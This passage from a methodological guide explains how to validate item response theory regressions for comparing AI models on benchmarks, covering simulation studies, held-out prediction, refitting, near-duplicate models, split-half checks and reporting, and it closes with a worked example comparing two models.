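In simulations with 1,000 AI models, Qu and colleagues found that raising the number of items from 200 to 5,000 made the ability estimates more accurate but did little for the difficulty and discrimination estimates. When they instead held the items at 1,000 and raised the number of AI models over the same range, the difficulty and discrimination estimates improved and the ability estimates changed little. A benchmark with many items and few AI models can therefore rank the models well while its difficulty estimates are too inaccurate to tell which of two items is harder.

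Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied this situation in 18,000 simulation conditions. They took realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six benchmarks, generated answers from three common formulas, and compared four ways of fitting them:

- marginal maximum likelihood, which finds the best-fitting item parameters while averaging over possible abilities
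- Markov chain Monte Carlo, the method that uses chains
- variational inference, which saves time by approximating the plausible values with a simple distribution
- a pair of linked neural networks

The classical methods could be impractical on large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle the size, but their item estimates and rankings could be unreliable when there were few AI models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. Both conditions are common, since a leaderboard may have a few strong systems and a cluster of weak ones. Bulut cites the work as finding that 30 AI models are too few to estimate item parameters well.

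In the simulations by Qu and colleagues, the widely used program mirt failed on tables with 1,000 AI models and 2,000 or more items, and py-irt, which uses variational inference, was much less accurate than the other programs. With few AI models, an evaluator usually has time to run the slower MCMC chains, and the Rasch model is safer than a regression that also estimates discriminations.

### Predicting held-out results

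A recovery simulation generates its answers from the regression's own formula, so it cannot show that the formula suits real AI models. To test that, the evaluator has to hide some real results, fit the regression to the rest, and check how well it predicts the hidden ones. The conclusions the evaluator can draw depend on which results were hidden.

| Hidden | What the regression has to predict from | What good predictions support |
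|---|---|---|
| Scattered answers | The AI model's other answers and other AI models' answers to the item | The form of the regression |
| Whole items | The items' covariates | The difficulty measures |
| Whole AI models | Difficulties estimated from other AI models, plus a few answers or covariates for the new one | Use of the same difficulties for new AI models |

Predicting the results used for fitting is much easier than predicting new ones. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) compared fitted and actual success rates on items from six benchmarks and found a typical error of 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points. As the paper notes, this does not test predictions on new data. A regression with separate parameters for each item can match that item's success rate almost automatically.

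The easiest real test is to hide scattered answers and predict them. Paquin and Jain hid 5% of their MMLU answers, about 700,000 in all, to test whether AI models needed separate abilities for science and other subjects. Estimating two abilities per AI model predicted the hidden answers better than estimating one, by 8.2 standard errors, but log loss improved by only 0.0003 per answer. With this many answers, a test can detect differences too small to matter.

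If an AI model attempts each item several times, the evaluator should hide all its attempts at an item together, because any attempts left visible would largely give away the hidden ones. The evaluator should also check where the predictions fail. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026), which searches for wrong answer keys, reports that its regression predicted hidden answers well overall, and that the remaining errors were concentrated in the parts of benchmarks with many wrong keys.

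Hiding whole items tests the covariates only if the predictions use them. *Beyond Scores* hid a tenth of the items at a time but gave every hidden item the same default difficulty, so its predictions tested its table of required skills but not any measure of difficulty. Predicting items from an unfamiliar benchmark is harder than predicting hidden items from a familiar one. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) improved predictions for new questions within a scenario (a set of similar tasks), but its predictions across scenarios were much less reliable. An evaluator who plans to apply the covariates' weights to a new benchmark should test them by hiding whole benchmarks.

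*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* held out some AI models entirely. It used the remaining models to estimate item parameters and choose a short test, then checked how closely that test reproduced the held-out models' full scores. It ran the same check on 100 randomly chosen short tests of each length, because even random items can reproduce a score fairly well.

This kind of comparison can show that a regression predicts no better than a simple average. Bulut predicted the success rates of 36 held-out SWE-bench Verified runs whose AI model and scaffold had each appeared in other runs, but never together. The regression was off by an average of 7.4 percentage points, while the average of the same AI model's other runs was off by 7.2. Even a regression that predicts well may not be able to tell competitors apart. The football regressions predicted shots well but did not clearly distinguish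 between players.

### Refitting with other covariates and priors

An evaluator makes many choices that can't be settled from the data. To test how much these choices affect the results, the evaluator can refit the regression leaving out each covariate in turn, halving and doubling the widths of the priors on σ and τ, and adding or removing discrimination parameters. The main result to compare across these fits is the gap between the AI models, because some parts of a regression can change a lot without affecting it.

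Item difficulties are often less stable than abilities. When Paquin and Jain refitted their MMLU regression without discrimination, the new difficulties correlated at 0.894 with the old ones. In Bulut's study, leaving out discrimination hardly changed the abilities. A statement about one item therefore needs more checking than one about an AI model's overall ability.

Refitting without one AI model at a time shows whether any one of them has too much influence. Sun and colleagues did this for the benchmarks on which they tested 12 AI models, and concluded that 12 were enough to give stable estimates of item difficulty. It helps that they chose AI models of very different abilities and let each attempt an item up to 32 times. But any two of these refits share ten of their eleven AI models, so they would agree closely even if a different 12 AI models would have given different difficulties.

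### Near-duplicates and split halves

A leaderboard can also contain far less evidence than its length suggests, because developers often release many variants of the same system. Paquin and Jain analysed 1,000 MMLU entries and found 869 distinct checkpoints, or saved versions of an AI model, which came from only 50 combinations of base family and size.

Near-duplicate AI models tend to get the same items right and wrong, so a regression that treats them as independent counts much the same evidence repeatedly. In the extreme case, if 1,000 entries were 50 groups of 20 identical models, they would provide only as much evidence as 50 models. Standard errors for conclusions about AI models in general would then be too small by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. Real variants differ somewhat, so the actual factor is smaller.

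Paquin and Jain found that removing the repeated checkpoints changed their main correlations by no more than 0.002, and concluded that redundancy had inflated statistical significance but not effect sizes. However, they removed only 131 entries and kept the many variants of each base system. Land and Bikel were stricter, choosing 114 AI models so that no two models' records of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more.

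Near-duplicates also affect the split-half correlation, a common measure of reliability. Paquin and Jain randomly split their 1,000 entries in half and estimated the difficulty of every MMLU item separately in each half. The two sets of difficulties had a correlation of 0.992, and the difficulties had a standard deviation of 2.24, so the random error from using 500 entries was small, typically about 0.2.

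A correlation between the difficulties estimated from two random halves of the entries does not show that different AI models would give the same difficulties. With an average of 20 entries per combination of model family and size, a random split almost always puts some of each combination in both halves, so the two halves contain similar models. The correlation also does not reveal errors common to both halves, such as a wrong answer key.

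The correlation fell to 0.832 when Paquin and Jain split the AI models by age, comparing difficulties estimated from 99 early models with those from 606 recent ones. Random error alone would have lowered it only to 0.967. After correcting for that error, the early difficulties would explain about three-quarters of the variance in the recent ones. Difficulty also varied by model family. Between 30% and 45% of the items were noticeably easier or harder for Mixtral, Solar and Yi models than for Llama models of similar ability. An evaluator should therefore keep each family entirely in one half when splitting the AI models, and hide whole families when testing predictions.

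### What to report

A reader needs enough information to judge the comparison and, ideally, to repeat it.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The set of items compared | The result applies only to items like these |
| Which AI models answered which items, and why any answers are missing | Without enough shared items, the result depends heavily on the adjustment |
| The scaffold, the testing software and the settings | They can change a score as much as a change of AI model |
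| The difficulty measures, and their R² on held-out items | A weak measure can correct only a little of the difference in difficulty |
| The gap between the two AI models, with its interval | Two separate intervals do not give the uncertainty in the gap |
| The probability that one AI model is better | It answers the question that most readers have |
| The raw scores | They show how much the adjustment changed |
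| The gap under other covariates and priors | It shows whether the result depends on the evaluator's choices |

Published results often omit basic information about how the test was run. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, give the example of LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7% on MMLU with one set of testing software and 48.8% with another, a difference of 0.61 in log-odds. In their collection of results for 22,235 AI models, 98% of the rows do not identify the platform that ran the model. They propose a standard record of who ran a test and how, with an optional file for the answers to individual items, which others need in order to refit the regression. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such item-level data are essential to a science of AI evaluation.

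To find the probability that one AI model is better than another, the evaluator counts the share of plausible sets in which its ability is higher. A 95% interval for the difference in ability leaves out 2.5% at each end, so it lies entirely above zero only if this probability is above 97.5%. The probability for one pair does not apply to a whole ranking. An AI model with a 90% chance of being better than each of five rivals has a smaller chance of being better than all five, about 59% if the comparisons are independent. To estimate that chance, the evaluator should count the share of sets in which the model's ability is higher than all five rivals'.

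Suppose AI models P and Q each attempt 120 of a benchmark's 160 programming tasks once, with 80 tasks in common.

| AI model | Shared tasks solved | Other tasks solved | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 44 of 80 (55%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | 66 of 120 (55%) |
| Q | 36 of 80 (45%) | 27 of 40 (67.5%) | 63 of 120 (52.5%) |

With plausible values for the regression, the evaluator could report:

> P solved 55% of its tasks and Q solved 52.5%, using the same scaffold and settings. Both attempted 80 of the tasks, and each attempted 40 others. Q's 40 were easier, typically taking a skilled person half an hour, compared with two hours for P's. Human time explains about 40% of the variation in difficulty among tasks left out of the fit. After adjusting for difficulty, we estimate that P would solve 60% of all 160 tasks and Q 51%. The gap is 9 percentage points (95% interval −2 to 20), or 0.5 in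 log-odds (−0.1 to 1.1). There is a 94% probability that P is better at tasks like these, but Q could be equally good or slightly better. Doubling the width of the priors hardly changed the gap, while leaving out human time halved it. Unrecorded difficulty in Q's separate tasks could cancel P's lead only if it were equivalent to those tasks taking people about nine times as long.
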